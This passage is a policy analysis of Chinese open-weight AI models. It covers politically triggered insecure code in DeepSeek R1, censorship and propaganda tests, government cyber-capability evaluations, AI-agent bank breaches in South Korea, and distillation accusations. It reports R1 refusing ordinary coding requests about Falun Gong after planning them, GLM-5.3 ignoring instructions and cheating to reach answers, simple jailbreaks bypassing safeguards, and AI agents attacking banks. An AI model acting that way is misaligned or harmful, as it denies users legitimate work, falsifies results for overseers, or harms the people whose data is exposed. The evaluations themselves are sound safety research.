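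Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking example, because it gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers. The numbers give some support for this. Each version had 250 responses (50 tasks with five responses each), so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 in a baseline of the same size. If the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time for any one version, and CrowdStrike tried 121 versions. The company also states that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it did not publish averages for those groups, which would be stronger evidence.

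In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher using the name gersonkroiz reports that they and a colleague tried several ways to replicate the study but could not reproduce the effect. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. In one experiment, the grader marked 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a political prompt, which left little room for an increase. The researcher also cautions that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method and that neither replicator had a background in security.

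CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that the insecure code is an unintended effect of political training. If a model learns to treat "Falun Gong" as something bad, that association may also affect unrelated work, including code. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike adds that other models, whatever their origin, may have similar weaknesses with different triggers.

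According to Bot Mutiny, the committees support their fifth finding with independent research in which "some Chinese models" wrote less secure code in response to politically sensitive prompts. If they mean this study, the evidence covers only R1 and a smaller model distilled from it.

For most buyers, the ordinary quality of the code matters more. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested four models on 75 programming scenarios without political content. DeepSeek's V3.2 wrote secure code in 37 of them (49.3%), behind two OpenAI models and one from Google. The study then added innocent-sounding demands for particular features or simpler code. Under the strongest pressure, V3.2's score fell to 1.4%, and the other models lost their advantage over it. Any company that uses AI to write software therefore needs to check the code for security flaws, and code from DeepSeek may contain more of them.

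### Censorship and propaganda

Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Developers enforce such rules partly through filters in their chat services, which block some questions and delete some answers. Downloaded weights don't include these filters, but developers also train the model itself to avoid certain subjects or give official answers, and the weights retain the effects of that training.

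CrowdStrike found that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. Since no filter was in place, the refusal must have come from the weights. Alibaba's Qwen has similar gaps. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that it has "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

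CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which measured propaganda as well as refusals, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American reference models. The rates were fairly low. V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The questions covered sensitive subjects, so the rate in everyday business use would be far lower.

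The language of the question mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025 on a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A product built on it would give Chinese-speaking customers much more of the official line than English-speaking customers, who might hardly notice the slant.

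Asking questions in Chinese does not make every model lean further towards China. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that five of seven model families did so, but this pattern could be due to chance. The French model Mistral shifted the most. Qwen leaned strongly towards China in both languages, slightly more in English.

CNAS claims that ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is "deepening with every new model", which goes further than the published tests. In December 2025, CAISI ranked R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, even though it had also tested DeepSeek's later V3.1. CAISI did not publish censorship results for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, so its figures can't show whether censorship has increased since then.

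A more recent private test had mixed results. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI, using several languages and varying what the models knew about the person asking. Some Chinese models openly criticised the Chinese government. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Ozerov's measure of slant is broader than CAISI's because it counts favourable opinions of the Chinese government as well as false statements, so a model could score as pro-China without getting any facts wrong.

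Some kinds of slant seem specific to Chinese models. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) asked models about ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's borders. One type of error, which it calls political substitution, appeared only in DeepSeek's V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, not in the Google and Anthropic models tested alongside Qwen. Rigid portrayals of these communities were a broader problem, more common in Chinese than in English for Qwen and both American models.

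American models have geopolitical leanings too. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) changed only which country endorsed a policy, and the models' assessments of the policy changed with the endorser. In a security scenario, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reacted most strongly to Chinese or Russian support. This bias differs from denying a massacre, and no government ordered it, but a buyer who wants neutral policy analysis won't get it just by avoiding Chinese models.

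### Can retraining remove the slant?

Defenders of open weights reply that self-hosting keeps data under the user's control and that anyone who dislikes a model's politics can retrain it. The first claim holds up well, although bundled code, dishonest resellers and hijacking remain risks. The second is partly right, but how well retraining works depends on what a company starts with and how carefully it tests the result.

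Developers first train a base model on huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer in a certain style. *It's the humans, not the data* traces most geopolitical bias to this second stage, known as post-training. If that is right, a company that starts from a base model and does its own post-training could avoid much of the slant. A company that fine-tunes the finished chat model on its own customer-service records may keep the slant, because those records are unlikely to mention Taiwan or Tiananmen Square.

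Distillation can transfer the slant to another developer's model. CrowdStrike also tested one of the smaller Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It behaved largely as R1 did on the politically sensitive coding prompts, and often showed even stronger biases. Because its base model was American, the biases probably came from R1's answers. A label that listed only the base model would not show R1's influence.

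In the best-known attempt to remove censorship, the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in February 2025 to answer questions on subjects it had avoided, and released the result as R1 1776. Rager, Wendler and colleagues reported in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that a 70-billion-parameter version did answer such questions, but that some refusals in line with the party's positions came back in a compressed copy. Companies routinely compress models to save memory, so a company that has removed the censorship needs to test the exact version it plans to run, in every language its customers use.

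## Do downloadable weights put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

A criminal can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, just as a company can retrain one to remove censorship. Open release does put dangerous hacking capabilities in more hands, after a delay. In 2026 tests, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. There is much less evidence about biological weapons. The danger comes from publishing the weights and would be the same if an American company published them, so restricting which models American businesses may use would do little to reduce it.

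### What release takes away

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor and automatically screen customers' requests, close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack, fix a safeguard that users have learned to get around, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over copies that people run themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

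A downloaded model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. The chairmen of the two House committees write in their foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, that doing so costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Some control over downloadable models remains in practice. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2, so many users will rent access from a hosting company instead of running the model themselves. The company can monitor and ban them, though this stops careless or poor criminals more than it stops a state or a well-funded gang.

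### The government tests of July 2026

In one of two tests, UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, breaking into websites and finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). The easiest tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with ten years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

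UK AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field even when new.

The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from these results. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because there were only a few networks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than hacking.

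CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 focused on exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Its main test, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of milestones it reaches, from triggering the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 57.2%. Anthropic had announced that model in April and offered it only to vetted defenders because of its hacking ability. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw, since the patch shows where it is.

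In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused to build an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no stated malicious purpose. The second result matters more because attackers have no reason to reveal their intentions and honest security testers make much the same requests.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not that it has enough knowledge to help someone make a weapon. Anyone with the weights can also change how readily the model answers such questions.

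The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, four days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's score was a few points higher than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test mean little. Kimi K3 was still far behind the American models. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

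In The Last Ones, the best American models got through an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, Kimi K3 through 17 and GLM-5.2 through 11. TechInformed notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is probably less than half of the work. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, but it was enough for the institutes to conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

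### Do the tests understate open models?

UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Critics think the underestimate is larger. In tests by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 detected vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. A security tester's blog post, *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, reports that the older GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws that the tester had already discovered, including one at a major American bank. The benchmark is private, so others cannot repeat it, but developers also cannot have trained their models on it.

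Much of the disagreement is about which skill to measure. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far behind on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). A test of detection alone may therefore show no lag. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores aren't comparable with CAISI's, because Z.ai ran the test with different software and, according to its model card *GLM-5.3*, combined the milestones the model reached across three versions of each task.

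The official comparisons also tested the American models with their extra filters turned off, to measure their full ability. The public cannot get those versions, so a criminal who signs up for Opus 4.8 has to get past the filters. For that criminal, the open-weight model is closer to the best available tool than the scores suggest.

The Chinese models also cost less to use. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, so an attacker could get about 45 successes with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts cannot get a model past a step it is unable to do, but they suit a criminal who is willing to break into any poorly secured company.

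The network tests are also easier than many real attacks. The Last Ones has a built-in path to the goal, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes it might fail quickly against a bank with a competent security team.

### GLM-5.3 and the size of the lag

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, after a two-week delay for safety work. CAISI assessed the model on 17 September and found that it was the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers compared it with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models could build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article on the dispute. A difference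 that small could easily be due to chance.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had announced several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but such systems do not come with the download.

Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if governments distrust open ones, so independent results are useful. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete any of these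 attacks, which no publicly tested model could complete at the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). One reason to be wary of high scores is that, in separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating, as Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports.

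On an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates compare as follows:

| Tester | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Models from January–September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6–10 months |
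| AISI (UK) | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI (UK) | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | 4–5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |

The fifth lag runs from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

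The committee chairmen write in their foreword that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind", especially in hacking. Six months is still a reasonable estimate of the lag, but a lag of that length is no longer safe. In April 2026 the American frontier model was Mythos Preview, which its developer considered too dangerous for general release. By September anyone could download a similar model, GLM-5.3. Most people had never had access to Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have been their first chance to use a model of that kind.

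### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Smalley calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. About 25,000 of the people affected were customers of Shinhan Bank. The attacker got into Shinhan through a service that loan recruiters use, according to *AI tools suspected in South Korea's Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers, and Hana Bank reported 89.

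The evidence that the attacker used a Chinese tool is fairly good. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators found traces of ARTEX, a program developed in China that automatically searches for weaknesses and plans attacks. Security testers use such programs to check systems with the owner's permission. President Lee Jae Myung was more cautious than some headlines, saying that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

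The link to DeepSeek rests on a claim by one private company, CrowdStrike, which said on 7 October that the attacker had run ARTEX with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. CrowdStrike said the attacker had also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model, in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking criminal who wanted money, and that police were still examining whether one person or an organised group was responsible. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) describes the hacker as unidentified. The internet addresses behind the attacks led to at least 12 countries, so they are weak evidence of where the attacker was.

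The committee chairmen call the South Korean case "an early warning". It is a persuasive warning about automated hacking but weaker evidence about downloadable weights, because an attacker can also use DeepSeek's models through its API, where DeepSeek could in principle notice and cut off the account. The presence of Grok suggests that the attacker was willing to use whatever worked. If CrowdStrike is right, ARTEX ran on a model from DeepSeek's cheaper Flash line, so when the target is a poorly defended bank service, a model's price may matter more than the months by which the strongest open models trail the frontier.

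The day before CrowdStrike's announcement, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, argued that the case for banning open models had weakened because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released, according to Blanco. CrowdStrike's findings have since undercut this argument, although they indicate that GLM-5.3 played only a part in the breaches. The argument was never very strong, because a hacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer, and victims seldom learn which model an attacker used. Hackers had already shown interest in GLM models by June, when they were discussing on Russian-language forums how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

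### What defenders gain

Open release also gives these abilities to the people who protect software. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A filter that looks for signs of hacking tends to flag a victim's questions too. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that self-hosting also lets a company examine confidential code and security logs in-house.

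Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. By its own count, its models have found 2,436 in 269 projects, including more than 1,000 that it rates critical or high. Anthropic, which never published the weights of Mythos Preview, reports that the vetted defenders who used the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is the best reply to the argument that open weights help defenders, because a closed developer can give defenders a head start, while an open release gives everyone access at once. But the head start reaches only the organisations the developer selects, which may not include a volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

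Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly people install updates. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, but the published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed the fix remains exposed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks that took full control of the machine. If GLM-5.3 is about as good at building exploits, anyone can now attempt the same with a downloaded model. A company that installs fixes within days can still benefit from better bug-finding, but one that takes months is probably worse off than before.

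### Would banning Chinese models reduce the danger?

Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do very little about hackers. If Congress barred companies from using GLM-5.3, Airbnb and DoorDash would obey, but criminals could still download it from servers around the world, so the number of people able to misuse it would hardly change. Misuse is often raised together with insecure products, political slant and dependence, but a ban on business use is aimed only at those other three worries.

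A developer's nationality matters indirectly. Chinese developers publish the open-weight models most capable of hacking, and the US government has less influence over Z.ai than over OpenAI. A ban might also make open release less attractive, because these developers would lose some foreign customers. That effect would probably be small, since companies such as Airbnb pay them nothing, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more than a year and a half after the United States put the company on the Entity List.

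A ban would also leave some American defenders without a tool that their attackers would still have. Large companies could turn to closed American models, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that these are not always a substitute in an emergency. Read literally, the call for American alternatives might mean that the government should instead pay for American open-weight models as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploits, but that would add to the same danger.

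The committees also recommend sharing threat information and strengthening defences, which fits this problem much better. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become freely available. This approach works whichever country the next open-weight model comes from, but defenders get only a few months at a time.

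## Were the Chinese models copied from American ones, and should that affect policy?

Chinese developers very probably trained some of their models on answers they obtained from American models against the owners' terms. "Copied" is too strong, because a model's answers reveal only part of what it can do and very little about how its developer built it. The public evidence doesn't show how much the Chinese companies gained from this training. That matters for policy because, if they gained little, cutting off their access to the answers would do little to slow them down.

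### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at mathematics. It could send the teacher 100,000 problems, discard the solutions that fail a check, and fine-tune the student on the rest. That costs far less than hiring mathematicians to write the solutions. OpenAI reports that the developers it accuses of distillation now also use its models to filter training data and to imitate the people who rate a model's answers, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to Congress from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

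The student model keeps its own weights and internal design. Someone who stole the teacher's weights would have the entire model at once, a danger Mahmood discusses separately. The accusations against Chinese developers in this section are that they trained on the teacher's answers, not that they stole its weights.

Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. DeepSeek did this with R1. The complaint is that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission. The American companies' terms forbid customers to train rival models on their models' answers, and the companies also restrict access from China.

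### The accusations

In April 2025 the House China Select Committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. By Mahmood's account, that first effort was probably small, with a few accounts producing a few thousand examples. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported larger campaigns. According to Lawfare, Google described one of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, leaving about 3 million for the other companies it accused, including DeepSeek.

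The White House made the same charge on 23 April. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He argued that distillation lets them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026). *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged that the distilled models lack the originals' full capabilities. In July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

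The most detailed public accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation campaigns (2026) names the five main developers of Chinese open-weight models and StepFun, a Shanghai company. The agencies accuse all six of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The row on Z.ai follows the summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

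| Company | Period alleged | American models it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies believe the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered the campaigns. They also call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can put great effort into something that improves its models only a little.

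The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek and Moonshot extracted skills from, and the skills they say each company took, such as reasoning, software engineering and legal work. The lists don't include the account records that would let an outsider check who sent the queries. American companies can see those records, and several have made similar accusations. This makes large-scale extraction likely, although the American companies compete with the ones they accuse.

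Some details in the lists are careless. The agencies name GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Both came out after that period, and R1 had been released in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. These mistakes and oddities don't undermine the general accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as established.

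The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. DeepSeek probably paid little for that data, since even 10 billion output tokens would cost $250,000 at the $25 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 4.8. If distillation made the $5.6 million figure misleading, the main reason is that DeepSeek avoided the much larger expense of developing the same skills itself.

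The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China make a similar claim in the third finding of their November report, that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They also blame American firms for "helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The Select Committee makes the strongest claim in a separate report, concluding that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without stolen model capabilities, imported chipmaking equipment and memory, and restricted American chips that it uses through foreign cloud services. Because that conclusion is about all of these together, it could be true even if distillation mattered least.

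The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, but the accusation is that Chinese companies used false accounts and broke terms they had agreed to.

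### How much of the models' ability does distillation explain?

Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. His best evidence that it matters a great deal is how far Chinese models trail American ones, which Epoch AI puts at an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood argues that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap, whereas distillation naturally would, because developers can't distill a model until it is available.

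The timing is a problem for this argument, because the gap goes back to 2023 but the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". If distillation were the main reason Chinese companies keep up, the gap should have narrowed once the campaigns began, unless something else, such as the shortage of advanced chips, held the companies back at the same time. A regular gap of a few months could also arise if developers read American research, saw which products succeeded and then built their own versions.

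The amount of distilled text doesn't show how much it contributed to a model, because a small set of examples can change a model's behaviour substantially, especially late in training. A few billion tokens of distilled answers would be around a thousandth of the trillions used to train a leading model. But most of that total is ordinary text from the internet, while the distilled answers are examples of exactly the skills a developer wants. DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which is a popular piece of evidence against the company. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the internet is full of ChatGPT's answers and a model can pick up the name from them.

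Published Chinese research is good evidence that distillation is not the whole explanation. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the same House hearing as Mahmood that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent". He pointed to advances that American researchers recognise as genuine:

- DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, that needs less computation and memory. Z.ai has adopted it.
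- Moonshot built a different attention design that handles up to a million tokens at a time at much lower cost.
- Moonshot also designed Kimi K2 Thinking to store its weights at low precision, which makes it cheaper to run.

A company can't learn such designs from a chatbot's answers. However, most of these advances make models cheaper rather than more capable, so they explain the low prices better than the skill at programming or reasoning. They can also improve capability indirectly, because a company that saves computation can use it for more training. Chan attributes China's ability to keep up despite export controls to a mix of efficiency, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

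Uneven performance might be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building software exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so data taken from Claude would rarely include answers to them, and a model trained on that data might have this same weakness. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

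A month after Moonshot published K3's weights, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which built exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model only vetted defenders could use. If Anthropic's blocks explain K3's weakness, Z.ai must have found a way around such blocks or developed much of this skill itself.

A direct test of how much distillation helped would be to train the same model twice, with and without answers from American models, and compare the results. The Chinese developers could do this but have no reason to publish the outcome. On current evidence, distillation probably helped them acquire particular skills sooner and more cheaply, but the public evidence is not enough to support the claim that it is the core of their progress.

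### Should it affect policy?

Supporters of sanctions argue that American companies lose revenue they need for their next models if Chinese companies can copy their work and give it away. An American company might spend billions developing an ability that a Chinese company can largely acquire by asking the American model questions. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that this practice, called distillation, is a loophole in chip export controls. Those controls are meant to make advanced training difficult in China, but a company that trains on an American model's answers benefits from computing done in the United States.

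A lawsuit is also a weak remedy against a company in China that signed up under false names. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the White House memorandum treats existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate for extraction on this scale. These points make a good case for penalising large-scale account fraud, even if the fraud contributed little to the final model.

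It is harder to argue that American users should give up the models because using them rewards theft. A business that pays Moonshot for its API rewards the company financially. But Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so Alibaba gains mainly publicity, and Airbnb would bear most of the cost of switching. A buyer also can't judge a model's security by whether it was distilled. A company worried about agent hijacking needs to test for it, wherever the training data came from.

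The opposing view is that breaking terms of service is a breach of contract and a matter for the courts. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a sanctions law that relies on them lets a private company help decide what the government punishes. American developers are also in a weak position to complain, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking, and many authors and publishers have sued them for it. One difference is that reading a public web page doesn't require a false account. But a government that objects to Chinese companies training models on Claude's answers without permission will have trouble explaining why Claude could be trained on novels without the novelists' permission.

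Sanctions could also hurt American companies that use the models. *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), suggests the harm would be small. CBO expected the leading sanctions bill to affect very few people and entities, and to cost American businesses well under $214 million a year. But it published that estimate in May, before the security agencies named six companies. Sanctions on a company as large as Alibaba could affect far more American businesses than CBO assumed.

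### H.R. 8283

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would give the Secretary of State 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The State Department would publish the names of recent attackers. The president could freeze their American assets and prohibit business with them, and a government committee would vote on whether to add certain attackers to the Entity List.

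That vote would cover only extraction after the Secretary's assessment, so the campaigns in the September advisory would not trigger it by themselves. The listing might not deter much extraction either. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, yet the agencies accuse it of extracting billions of tokens by mid-2026.

The bill defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Extraction would qualify if the extractor got around access controls, used false credentials or broke terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, or from how closely their timing matched another model's development. The definition could cover a Canadian university group that used Claude under its own name and trained a small model on the answers, if Anthropic's terms forbade it. An American company that did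 the same would not face the bill's penalties, because the bill targets only foreign organisations.

何 reports proposals to narrow the bill's definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protect open-source and safety research. These changes would keep the bill aimed at the conduct the American companies describe and spare most of the researchers it might otherwise affect.

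The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the bill on 22 April. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. A milder bipartisan bill from October would instead develop federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

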